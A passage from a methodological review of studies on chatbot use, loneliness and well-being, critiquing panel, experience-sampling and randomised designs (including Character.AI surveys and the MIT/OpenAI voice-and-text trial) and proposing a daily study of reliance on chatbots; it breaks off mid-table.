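| Outcome a year later | Path from earlier intensity, all 439 | Path from earlier intensity, 331 continuing users |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship, rated as a purpose | 0.32 | 0.28 |
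| Companionship, in people's own description | 0.20 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The figures for all 439 people reflect both changes in how much users confide and whether they keep using the chatbots. Suppose everyone scores 5 on self-disclosure at the start and nobody who keeps using the chatbots changes. If 90% of intensive users and 60% of light users continue, and those who quit count as zero, the averages a year later are 4.5 and 3. The intensive users now look more open than the light users, although no continuing user confides more than before. Intensive users of Character.AI were more likely to continue, so the second column is a better guide to whether people open up. It is also biased, because light users who stay for a year may be those who always liked confiding in chatbots.

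A change in the questionnaire also affects the companionship figures. In the first survey, participants chose one main reason for using the chatbots. In the second, a year later, they rated how much they used them for each of four purposes. A man who used Character.AI mostly for fun but also a good deal for company would have counted as a non-companionship user in the first survey and could have scored high in the second without changing how he used it. If intensive users often have such mixed motives, part of the 0.32 reflects companionship use that already existed at the first survey. The question asking people to describe their relationship with the chatbots stayed the same, and it gives the smaller coefficients.

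Among the 331 continuing users, 173 (52%) described some form of companionship in the first survey and 217 (66%) in the second. The same people answered both times, so the increase can't have come from newcomers. But more people mentioned several kinds of use in the second survey (180, up from 153), which makes any one kind more likely to come up. When the researchers sorted the descriptions into finer categories, the shares hardly changed. "Supportive companion" went from 40.2% to 42.3%, and advisers for reflection and support, the category closest to personal, reflective reliance, went from 7.6% to 7.3%.

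Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different sides of engagement reinforce each other, but their evidence that companionship and disclosure increase later intensity is mixed. People who gave companionship as their main reason for use scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on intensity a year later, but people who described the chatbots as companions did not score significantly higher (0.03), and neither did people who disclosed more (−0.03). The evidence that intensity increases later disclosure is clearer. However, the intensity scale includes questions about attachment, so this result may mean that people who were already attached to their chatbots later confided in them, regardless of how many hours they spent using them.

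On balance, the study offers some evidence that intensive users become more personal, with a path coefficient of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 depending on the measure, but none that they come to use chatbots more for reflection.

### Well-being a year later

In their subtitle, Zhang and colleagues present sustained AI companionship as a predictor of lower well-being through less contact with other people. This suggests that use comes first and lower well-being follows, but the data contain only part of that sequence.

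People who reported more intensive chatbot use in the first survey also tended to report it in the second (0.42). More intensive use in the second survey was associated with lower well-being in that same survey (−0.08), after adjusting for earlier well-being and intensity. Multiplying the two gives the indirect path of −0.03. Only the first association runs from one survey to the next. The second links two answers from the same questionnaire, so it would look the same if people had turned to chatbots because their well-being fell during the year. The indirect paths through self-disclosure and through people's own descriptions of companionship, both −0.02, have the same problem.

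Earlier intensity had no significant direct association with later well-being (−0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06). This is little reassurance, because the direct path excludes anything that passes through continued use, which is how a lasting habit would be expected to do harm. Adding the path through continued use brings the total to about −0.06, close to medium-sized by the usual benchmarks for such models. However, stable differences between people could easily produce a path of that size. They produced one twice as large in the previous section's example, where use and reliance did not affect each other.

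The researchers had only two surveys, so they could not fit an RI-CLPM, which needs at least three. If intensive users tend to have lower usual well-being, many of those who scored high in the first survey will have dropped back toward their usual level a year later, and the drop will appear in the model the researchers used instead as an effect of intensive use.

With two waves of data, researchers can subtract each person's first score from their second, which removes stable differences between people. They can then check whether people whose intensity of use rose also lost well-being, but this comparison cannot show which change came first.

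The researchers knew they had measured use and well-being at the same time, and tried to address this by simulating use at points between the two surveys. They mixed each person's two use scores in different proportions, then reran the models. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. This could mean that most of the association came from answers given on the same day, or that recent use mattered more than use a year earlier.

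The gap between surveys also varied, with a mean of 362.5 days and a standard deviation of 88. Each coefficient therefore averages over people who waited about nine months and people who waited about fifteen. Character.AI may have changed its models or moderation in that time, and the researchers had no access to its records.

### Who came back, and what the correction does

Only 37.1% of the original participants answered the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific and the team couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 480 people who remained, more than nine in ten took part.

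People with higher intensity or higher well-being in the first survey were less likely to return for the second. This produces a composition effect in the study's summary tables. Average life satisfaction among Character.AI users was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, on a seven-point scale, but the first figure describes all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, who were less happy on average to begin with. Average agreement with "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" fell from 4.03 to 2.84, and at least some of that drop must also come from the change in who answered.

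Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, as they had for the donated chats in their earlier survey. They used each person's answers in the first survey and the number of tasks the person had previously completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. From this chance they calculated the inverse Mills ratio, which is high for people who returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so. It is 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance and 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance. They then added the ratio to the main models as a control variable.

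Someone who returns despite a low predicted chance of doing so probably has some unmeasured reason, such as an unusual interest in the subject. If that reason is also connected with well-being, well-being will vary with the ratio among those who returned, and including the ratio in the model removes the resulting bias. In the intensity model, the ratio had almost no association with later well-being (0.01), which suggests that dropout did not distort that result much.

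The correction for dropout needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no connection of its own with the outcome. The researchers used the number of past Prolific tasks, where one standard deviation more roughly doubled the odds of returning. That lack of connection is doubtful when the outcome is time spent with other people, because someone who fills in surveys all day may be at home alone a great deal. In the researchers' models, people who returned despite being unlikely to spent more time with others in person (0.18). Either dropout distorted the figures for in-person time, and the correction is valid, or frequent survey-takers see fewer people, and the correction is misleading. The data can't show which is true. This matters because in-person time is central to the claim that chatbots displace friends.

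### Asking for advice, and other kinds of use

The studies so far treat social use as a single category. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and separated their ChatGPT use into conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, writing, programming, organising data and translation. The researchers used a parallel process latent change model, which estimates where people start on each variable and how much they change, then relates the starting points and changes to one another.

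At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier, and this loneliness was linked to lower well-being. The researchers did not find this indirect link over the six months, and they suggest that the effects may be short-lived. Selection explains the pattern at least as well, since lonely people have fewer others to ask and would rely more on ChatGPT for advice even if it never affected them. People's habits may also have changed too little in six months for any effect to show.

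Seeking advice is close to personal, reflective reliance, so the absence of a longitudinal link is relevant here, but the advice could concern a tax form as easily as a marriage. The only harmful association over time was with programming, which predicted a decline in well-being that was not mediated by loneliness. It would be unwise to build a theory on this result, because with seven kinds of use there is about a 30% chance that at least one would reach significance if none had any effect, treating the tests as independent. The decline may also reflect a harder six months at work among people who started programming more.

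### Motives and later problematic use

For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults in August 2025 who had taken part in a five-week experiment the previous summer, so the data cover three points over about 14 months. Participants had rated how much they used AI for escape, company, entertainment and getting things done. People whose overall motivation to use AI was one standard deviation higher in August 2024 scored 0.37 points higher a year later on a five-point scale of problematic use. All four motives predicted problematic use, but the researchers do not rank them because scores for escape and company bunched at the bottom of the scale and scores for getting things done bunched at the top.

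The researchers then examined what might connect motives with problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link for social motives and 52% for escape, while frequency of use accounted for 22% and 17%. They conclude that what people use AI for matters more than how much they use it.

This fits the earlier finding that hours of use alone are a poor indicator of loneliness, but the comparison is biased in favour of emotional use. The problematic use scale covers turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is hard to distinguish from using one "to manage my feelings", and participants answered both sets of questions in the same survey. The team also left out two of the original scale's questions because another scale in the survey covered similar ground. Those questions, on failed attempts to cut down and on irritability without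 access, cover some of the clearest signs of lost control.

The larger weakness is that Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, in the last survey. Someone who already had trouble controlling their use in 2024 would probably have reported strong motives then and problematic use in 2025, so their motives would look like an early warning even though the problem already existed. Motives were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 across the final year, so they may describe the kind of person who ends up with a high problematic use score more than they signal change. Problematic use scores were mostly low, with only seven people above the midpoint of the scale.

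Loneliness in June 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), while loneliness at the time of the final survey did (0.29). If lonely people were simply more prone to problematic use, as a selection explanation implies, the first correlation should have been larger. With only 114 people, though, its 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.21, so a modest link is still possible. Mental-health conditions were also less common in the final sample than among people who dropped out (47% against 74%), and loneliness may matter most for people with these conditions.

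### Feeling supported by a chatbot

In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) reports results from 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges, surveyed three times about eight weeks apart. Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots, with items such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". These items don't measure how much students used chatbots, since a student can feel well supported by ten minutes a day. The models left out time spent, which averaged 38.5 minutes a day.

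Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third (−0.17), but the same association between the first and second surveys was small and not significant (−0.04). In both intervals, students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more anxiety about social situations (0.16), and anxious students later reported more loneliness (0.20 and 0.23). The reduction in loneliness appeared among students with strong support from family and friends (−0.29) but not among those with little (−0.02). If that difference held up, chatbots would do less to reduce loneliness among people with little support, who need the help most.

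These estimates come from a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM). Hu tried a random-intercept version (RI-CLPM) but could not get a stable solution, so the results do not separate stable differences between students from changes within each student. Students who are always anxious around people may always find chatbots comforting, and that alone could produce a positive path from support to anxiety. Hu also added paths to the model after the first version fitted poorly. The colleges recruited whole classes, but the data did not record who was in which class, so the standard errors are probably too small.

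Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The share of students above the screening threshold for depression rose from 55.0% to 72.9% between the second and third surveys, but the average score rose only from 12.39 to 12.45, and the spread of scores stayed about the same. Support from family and friends in the first survey predicted loneliness weakly after eight weeks (−0.05) but very strongly after sixteen (−0.45). Until someone explains these jumps, the smaller coefficients deserve little weight.

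There is even less evidence on younger people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, concludes that distress may lead adolescents to use chatbots and that problematic use may in turn worsen their distress, but that most of the evidence still comes from surveys at a single point in time.

### The panels side by side

The table lists the direction each study found and the weakness that most limits what it can show about cause.

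| Study | Waves | Model | Direction found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | Four, four months apart | Earlier scores predicting later ones, in both directions | Loneliness to use on both measures; use to loneliness on one | Exploratory, and the path from use rests on a single question |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two, about a year apart | Regressions and path models, corrected for dropout | Intensity to later companionship use and disclosure; no significant direct path to well-being | Cannot separate stable differences from change |
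| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | Repeated over six months | Parallel process latent change model | Advice-seeking linked to loneliness at one time but not over time | Many kinds of use tested over a short period |
| Suh and colleagues | Three, over 14 months | Regressions and mediation models | Motives to later problematic use | Problematic use measured only once |
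| Hu | Three, eight weeks apart | CLPM | Feeling supported to more social anxiety, and to less loneliness in one of two intervals | Measures support rather than use; stable differences remain |

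## Using experience sampling to follow use from day to day

In experience sampling, people answer short questionnaires on their phones several times a day for a week or more. Unlike surveys taken months apart, these can show whether someone opens a chatbot because they feel lonely that evening, and how they feel an hour after closing it. Researchers have often used experience sampling to study teenagers and social media, but rarely to study chatbots.

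### Prompts, wording and logs

In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) followed 63 Dutch pupils aged 14 and 15 for a week. An app prompted the pupils six times a day, at random moments within fixed blocks of time that avoided lessons. They usually had 30 minutes to start each two-minute questionnaire. They completed 83% of the questionnaires, giving 2,155 responses.

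At each prompt, the pupils reported how many minutes of the past hour they had spent on their favourite apps and answered the question "How happy do you feel right now?" The reported use therefore comes before the reported feeling. If the second question had asked how happy they had been since the last prompt, the happiness might have come first.

If participants get a prompt every three hours but report only on the past hour, their answers miss two thirds of the time between prompts. Asking about use "since the last prompt" covers the whole day, but the periods then differ in length, so researchers need to record how long each one was.

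Logs make this choice unnecessary because they show when each session began and ended. *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) matched phone logs with 7,874 questionnaires from 225 young people in Spain and with two much smaller Dutch samples, so it could examine phone use in the hour before and the hour after each questionnaire. A chatbot study could do the same with exported conversations, which also show what people talked about.

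The timing of the questionnaires matters too. For two weeks, participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026) filled in a diary entry after each conversation in which they sought emotional support from AI. This is a good way to learn how people experience such conversations, but the diary has no entries from times when people had not been chatting, so it cannot show whether they felt better or worse than they otherwise would have.

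People also miss prompts, especially in the middle of an intense conversation with a companion at midnight. Multilevel models, the usual method for such data, use all the answers people give, but the results can still be biased if people miss prompts at unusual times. Suppose the logs show that people had been chatting before 30% of the prompts they missed but only 15% of those they answered. The answers then underrepresent chatting, and probably some of the loneliest evenings. Researchers should report this comparison and include recent logged use and time of day when they model or weight the missing answers.

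### Separating a person's average from their deviations

Let L*ᵢₜ* be the loneliness of person *i* at prompt *t*, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let U*ᵢₜ* be the minutes they have spent with a chatbot since the previous prompt. If Ū*ᵢ* is their average use over the study, a simple multilevel model is

L*ᵢₜ* = a + BŪ*ᵢ* + W(U*ᵢₜ* − Ū*ᵢ*) + p*ᵢ* + error,

where p*ᵢ* covers everything else that makes this person generally more or less lonely than others. Subtracting each person's own average from their use is called person-mean centring. B describes how people with different average use differ in loneliness, and W describes how a person's loneliness differs when they have chatted more than they usually do.

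Suppose B is 0.40 points per minute and W is 0.05. Ana averages 10 minutes of chatting between prompts and Ben averages 30. At one prompt, both have chatted for 20 minutes since the last one, which is 10 more than usual for Ana and 10 fewer than usual for Ben. Ben's higher average adds 0.40 × 20 = 8 points to the predicted gap in loneliness between them, and their deviations subtract 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, so the model predicts that Ben is 7 points lonelier than Ana.

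The difference between the two coefficients, B − W, compares people who have just chatted for equally long but have different habits. Here it is 0.35 points for each minute by which their average chat times differ. It would be zero if heavy and light users were otherwise alike and chatting affected loneliness only for the next few hours. A positive value could reflect either selection or the effect of months of chatting.

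Authors should say how they entered use in the model. If they include each person's average alongside their uncentred minutes, the coefficient for the average is B − W instead of B, and a reader could easily mistake 0.35 for the between-person slope.

Beyens and colleagues also controlled for each prompt's position in the sequence, a step called detrending. If people chat less as the novelty of a study wears off and become less lonely as a holiday approaches, chatting and loneliness will be linked within each person even if neither affects the other.

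### Finding out what came first

According to *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, the vast majority of experience-sampling studies of social media use and mood have tested only whether the two go together at the same moment, and most found no link. Even a link would not have shown whether use affected mood or mood affected use. Someone who has been chatting and feels lonely at three o'clock may have started chatting because they already felt lonely at noon.

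To examine both directions, researchers can put the answers in order. Let U and L now be deviations from a person's usual levels, with Uₜ covering the time between two prompts:

Uₜ = θLₜ₋₁ + δUₜ₋₁ + error

Lₜ = γUₜ + φLₜ₋₁ + error

If the prompts come at noon and three, the coefficient θ measures whether people who feel lonelier than usual at noon chat more than usual over the next three hours. γ measures whether people who chat more in those hours are lonelier at three than their loneliness at noon would predict.

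The second equation needs the term for earlier loneliness because loneliness persists. Suppose chatting has no effect, and loneliness at noon correlates at 0.3 with chatting by three and at 0.6 with loneliness at three. Chatting will still correlate at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with loneliness at three. After adjustment for loneliness at noon, γ is proportional to 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0, which is correct.

The adjustment fails if something between prompts affects both loneliness and chatbot use. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister at one o'clock, which makes her 20 points lonelier, and then talks to a chatbot, which makes her 5 points less lonely. At three she is 15 points lonelier than at noon. If she neither chats nor becomes lonelier on afternoons without a quarrel, the model will estimate that chatting makes her lonelier, although it helped. More frequent prompts would catch more such events.

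Time of day can also create a misleading association between chatting and loneliness. Suppose people's loneliness averages 40 in the evening and 30 in the daytime, whether or not they have been chatting, and that they have been chatting before 60% of evening prompts and 20% of daytime ones. If there are equal numbers of evening and daytime prompts, three quarters of the prompts that follow a chat are in the evening, but only one third of the others are. Average loneliness is therefore 37.5 after chatting and 33.3 otherwise, a gap of about 4 points even though chatting has no effect on loneliness. Including time of day and day of the week in the model removes this gap.

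Bad days are harder to adjust for because they follow no schedule. Researchers can compare prompts within the same day by subtracting each day's average as well as each person's, but this biases models that also include earlier loneliness. With six prompts a day, subtracting the day's average gives any two otherwise unrelated scores from that day a correlation of −1/5, which makes carry-over from one prompt to the next look weaker than it is. It is safer to ask participants about the day's events and also report results for ordinary days alone.

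Dynamic structural equation models combine this kind of lagged model with a multilevel one. Each person has their own average, their own carry-over from one moment to the next and their own effect of use, and the model estimates how these vary across people. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) used such models with time divided into two-hour steps, so that carry-over always referred to a two-hour interval, even when answers were a night apart. If half of a mood carries over every two hours, for example, only about 3% is left after ten. These models use irregularly timed data better than simpler ones do, but an unrecorded quarrel can bias their estimates just as easily.

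Phone use and loneliness are weakly linked in both directions. Elmer and colleagues found that people who had used their phones more than usual in the hour before a prompt tended to be slightly lonelier than usual, and that people who felt lonelier than usual used their phones slightly more in the following hour. Both links were clearest for social media apps. The standardised coefficients across all their outcomes ranged from 0 to 0.08. Social media use was more strongly linked to later loneliness in people who were generally lonely, so an average across everyone may understate the link for the people of most concern.

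### Whether people react differently

Because each participant answers many times, researchers can estimate a separate slope for each person. In the multilevel model, the average slope W becomes W + wᵢ, where wᵢ is the difference between person i's slope and the average.

Beyens and colleagues applied this to passive social media use, meaning reading or watching without posting or sending messages. In *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem*, Valkenburg (2021) used dynamic structural equation models to estimate the effect of social media use on each teenager's self-esteem. In the table, "near zero" means between −0.10 and 0.10.

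| Study | Link with | Negative | Near zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues, any passive use | Happiness | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Beyens and colleagues, time spent passively on Instagram | Happiness | 9% | 74% | 17% |
| Valkenburg, social media use | Self-esteem | 8% | 88% | 4% |

These figures show why relying on averages can mislead. Beyens and colleagues found no significant average link between passive use and happiness, although individual estimates ran from −0.24 to 0.68. But the shares vary widely with the measure, and the 10% in the first row is six teenagers.

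Estimates for individuals are also noisy when the series are short. The pupils in that study completed about 35 questionnaires each. If passive use had no link with happiness for anyone, each pupil's correlation would have a standard error of about 1/√34 = 0.17. About 28% of pupils would have correlations above 0.10 by chance, and another 28% would have correlations below −0.10.

Beyens and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the individual estimates from the multilevel model, which pulls uncertain ones towards the average. They also tested whether the slopes varied more than expected by chance, and found that they did for passive use but not for active use or overall time spent. There is therefore some evidence that teenagers differ, but much less evidence about which group a particular teenager belongs to.

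A better test is to measure the same people again. Pouwels and colleagues followed 297 Dutch teenagers for two three-week periods, six months apart, with 126 prompts in each period. The teenagers' average happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends were fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.7 between the two periods. The effects of social media on individual teenagers were not stable, with correlations of 0.11 for happiness, 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends.

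Pouwels and colleagues conclude that the effects change within people over time. They may be right, since the first COVID-19 lockdown in the Netherlands fell between the two periods. But noisy estimates of stable effects would also correlate weakly between periods, and they acknowledge that measurement error may have lowered the correlations. They also asked about social media use slightly differently the second time.

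For happiness, 49% of the teenagers fell into the same group (positive, negative or near zero, this time with a cut-off of 0.05) in both periods. I would expect about 39% to do so even if the two estimates were unrelated, based on the reported averages and spreads and assuming bell-shaped distributions. Researchers could separate noise from real change by estimating each person's effect separately from the odd- and even-numbered days of the same period. If those two estimates barely agree, comparing the two periods would reveal little about whether the effect lasted six months.

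Longer series also help. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100-day study of adolescents. It found negative effects on mental health for TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and positive or no effects for Snapchat and WhatsApp. For 13.6% of the adolescents, social media harmed one aspect of mental health and benefited another. A chatbot study that combines role-play on a companion app with advice from a general assistant could similarly miss two real effects that cancel out in the average.

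### Daily studies of chatbots

The best-known daily study of a chatbot, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), is an experiment rather than a record of ordinary use. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week or to a control condition. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and remembered details from earlier conversations. People in the chatbot group rated their loneliness before and after each conversation, while those in the control group rated it only once a day.

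Among the 314 people who completed all seven days with the chatbot, loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 out of 100 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. This drop occurred every day and was largest on the first. After their conversations, these people were also less lonely than the 362 people who completed the control condition.

A before-and-after comparison over the whole week would have been misleading, because the control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day, although its members only answered three questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins supportive.

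The comparison between the groups uses only the scores from after the conversations, but the scores from before them are more informative about lasting effects. The published results imply that the control group's loneliness score averaged about 36 over the week, nearly the same as the chatbot group's 36.6 before chatting. People who had talked to the chatbot the day before were therefore about as lonely as people who had no chatbot, which suggests that most of the relief had worn off by the next day. The gap between the groups also did not grow over the week. The abstract of a later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the result more precisely, as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

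The finding of momentary relief seems fairly secure. People who rate their loneliness twice in 20 minutes may guess what the researchers hope to find, but in another experiment the team asked only once, after the conversation. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion, compared with 36.9 among those who had used a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Waiting does not explain the relief, because in an earlier experiment people who did nothing for 15 minutes became lonelier (from 41.2 to 46.1). Talking to another person helped about as much as talking to the companion.

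In the week-long study, more people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because the chatbot group's daily session took about 20 minutes and the control group's took less than two. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The results were similar when the team included those who dropped out, and when they matched the groups on demographics.

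Because the researchers decided when people chatted, a quarrel or a lonely evening could not determine who used the chatbot. For the same reason, the study does not show when people choose to chat or whether they start to need the chatbot.

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by giving 19 people an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days and letting them check in whenever something happened. Participants completed 1,093 sessions, about four per person per day, and rated their feelings before and after the companion's guidance. They tended to feel more positive afterwards, and calmer if they had been anxious. But people often check in when they are upset, and most upsets fade somewhat anyway. Without ratings from similar moments when the same people did not use PAIR, we cannot separate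 the improvement from ordinary recovery. How often participants used PAIR did not reliably change over the two weeks, so there was no sign of escalating use, but two weeks is a short time for a habit to form.

### Why chats can relieve loneliness that keeps growing

People can feel better after each conversation without becoming less lonely over time. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a supportive chatbot, text another student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, students who texted the chatbot or a person felt less negative immediately afterwards. But only those who texted a person were less lonely at the end, and UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot was no more effective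 than the journal.

Over longer periods, the two results could even have opposite signs. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening, and each conversation makes him 6 points less lonely for three hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, this lowers his loneliness by 6 × 3/16 = 1.1 points. Suppose the habit also makes him see his friends slightly less, which raises his usual loneliness by 0.05 points a day. After 23 days, this increase exceeds the average relief. After four months, his usual level is 6 points higher, yet every conversation still makes him feel 6 points better. If asked whether the chatbot helps, he will say yes, which is correct about its effect each evening.

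A two-week study of this man would find the relief but probably miss the harm, because his usual level would have risen by only 0.7 points. A longer study could also miss the harm if the researchers detrended the data and reported only W, because detrending removes the slow rise. They should report the trend as a separate result and check whether it is steeper for people who chat more.

Dunigan Folk favours an explanation of this kind. His year-long panel found that social use of chatbots predicted more isolation on one of two measures, and he told 404 Media, a technology news site, that people may be talking to AI instead of having a more rewarding conversation with a person. The abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that mood and loneliness can change separately, since two weeks without AI reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on people's emotional state.

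Selection could produce the same combination of results. If the man's closest friends have moved away, he will grow lonelier over the year and talk to the chatbot more, and each conversation will still help. Daily data can test the displacement explanation, which also predicts that he will spend less time with other people than he otherwise would on evenings when he chats for longer than usual. If he mostly chats when nobody is available, the chatbot is probably not replacing anyone.

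### A daily study of personal, reflective reliance

None of these studies measured personal, reflective reliance. To measure it, a study could recruit about 300 adults within a week or two of their first personal conversation with a chatbot and follow them for three 14-day periods, at the start, after three months and after six months. With five prompts a day, each participant would receive 70 per period. Participants who stop using the chatbot should stay in the study.

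With their consent, logs would supply the time and length of each conversation. The questionnaire could then be short.

| Question | Period it covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How lonely do you feel? | Right now | Mood before the next chat and after the last one |
| Did a personal worry or decision come up, and how serious was it? | Since the last prompt | Occasions for reliance |
| What did you turn to first: your own thoughts, a person, a chatbot or something else? | Since the last prompt | Reliance |
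| Was there a person you could have asked? | Since the last prompt | Whether the chatbot replaced someone |
| Did anything upsetting happen, and when? | Since the last prompt | Time-varying confounders |

The outcome is the share of worries that someone takes to the chatbot first. A count of those worries could rise just because the person's life got harder. If a woman takes two of her four worries to the chatbot first in a quiet week and five of ten in a bad one, the count more than doubles, but she relies on it no more than before.

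Use needs to be split into three parts, because reliance may develop over months rather than days. The model would predict the log-odds that someone takes a particular worry to the chatbot:

log-odds = a*ᵢ* + b(average use over the whole study) + m(average use in this 14-day period − average over the study) + d(use in the past three days − average in this period) + s(seriousness of the worry) + terms for time of day and period

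Here b refers to differences between people, m to changes within one person from one period to the next, and d to changes within that person from day to day. Counting use only up to the previous night excludes the conversation about today's worry from the measure. A second model would test the reverse direction, whether people use the chatbot more, including for other purposes, in the few days after they take more worries to it than usual.

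| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Heavier use builds reliance over months | People whose use rises between periods do not take a larger share of their worries to the chatbot, and the confidence interval for m excludes any effect worth caring about |
| Heavy users were more reliant from the start | In the first period, people who later become heavy users take no larger a share of worries to the chatbot than others, and a gap opens only afterwards |
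| Reliance increases use | People do not use the chatbot more after days when they have taken more worries to it than usual |
| Bad spells increase both | The link is just as strong for minor worries and in periods without upsetting events |

A gap that opens only after the first period would not rule out selection entirely, because reflective people may become reliant faster, so the study should measure traits such as reflectiveness and attachment style before the first prompt.

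The researchers should also avoid labelling individuals. If people report about one worry a day, each contributes about 14 per period, and someone whose true share is 30% could easily score anywhere from about 6% to 54% by chance. Across 300 people, the chance error in the average is less than one percentage point, so the study could detect a modest rise in the group but not identify who had become more reliant.

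Asking people five times a day where they take their worries may also make them notice the habit and change it. To check, the researchers could randomly assign a third of the participants to skip the middle period. If that group relies on the chatbot more at six months than the rest, the questions probably reduced the others' reliance.

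## Randomising use, type of use or abstention

Daily questionnaires miss many of the events that make someone both lonely and keen to chat. Random assignment deals with such events without anyone having to record them. If a computer decides by chance who talks to a chatbot, a quarrel with a sister or a lifelong tendency to worry is equally likely in both groups. As long as people stay in the study, a difference between the groups at the end must come from the assignment or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

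Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about what was assigned. If everyone in a trial talks to a chatbot, some by voice and others by text, the trial shows how voice differs from text but not whether either is better than no chatbot. If participants decide for themselves how long to talk, comparing those who talk a lot with those who talk a little raises the same selection problems as a survey.

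### Voice, text and topic in the MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known chatbot trial assigned the type of use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. A third used text, a third a neutral voice with a professional manner, and a third a more expressive, engaging voice. Within each mode, some people chose their own topics, some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology. Phang and colleagues' comparison of emotional signs in voice and text came from the same trial.

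The team measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The dependence scale covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, and that people with personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, instead reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

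The models in the March version controlled for how many minutes a day people talked, while the main models in the revision control only for starting scores, age and gender. The revision's approach is better because the assigned mode affected the minutes, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can create a difference where there is none. People talked for 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

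Suppose that neither mode nor minutes of use affects loneliness, but that lonelier people like to talk for longer, so each extra minute is associated with 0.03 more points of loneliness. Suppose also that voice adds 1.5 minutes to everyone's chats. Someone who talks for 6 minutes by voice would have talked for 4.5 by text, and so is less lonely than someone who talks for 6 minutes by text. An analyst who adjusts for minutes will therefore find that voice users are 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045 points less lonely, and will wrongly attribute the difference to voice. Without the adjustment, the analyst will correctly find no difference between the groups.

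The revision still contains one hint of an effect. People given personal prompts ended up somewhat less dependent on the chatbot (−0.09, p = 0.05) and reported less problematic use. If talking about personal matters made people dependent, we would expect the opposite. But there were 16 comparisons (two voices against text and two kinds of prompt against free choice, for each of four outcomes), so this result could easily be due to chance.

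For loneliness, the lack of a difference between modes is informative because the groups were large. Loneliness scores ran from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start. If starting and final scores correlate at about 0.88, as the March results suggest, the standard error of the difference between two modes is roughly

0.77 × √(1 − 0.88²) × √(2/327) = 0.03 points.

The trial would therefore probably have detected a difference of 0.08 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

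The experiment by Fang and colleagues is much less informative about heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, while the top band in the Character.AI survey starts at three hours. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across all the conditions, but they point out that holidays or the season could explain this. Loneliness also fell in the control group of the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

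### Minutes that nobody assigned

Both versions of the paper report that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer did worse. In the March version, more daily time was associated with more loneliness at the end (0.03), less time with other people (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04), after adjusting for starting scores. The revised abstract says these people "voluntarily used the chatbot more". The word "voluntarily" matters because the researchers assigned the mode and the topic, but participants chose how many minutes to spend beyond the required five.

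That choice can produce the correlation even if talking to the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. In a hypothetical trial with two conditions of 100 people, 10 people in each condition have a bad month for reasons unrelated to the trial.

| People in each condition | Number | Minutes a day | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 90 | 5 | 0 |
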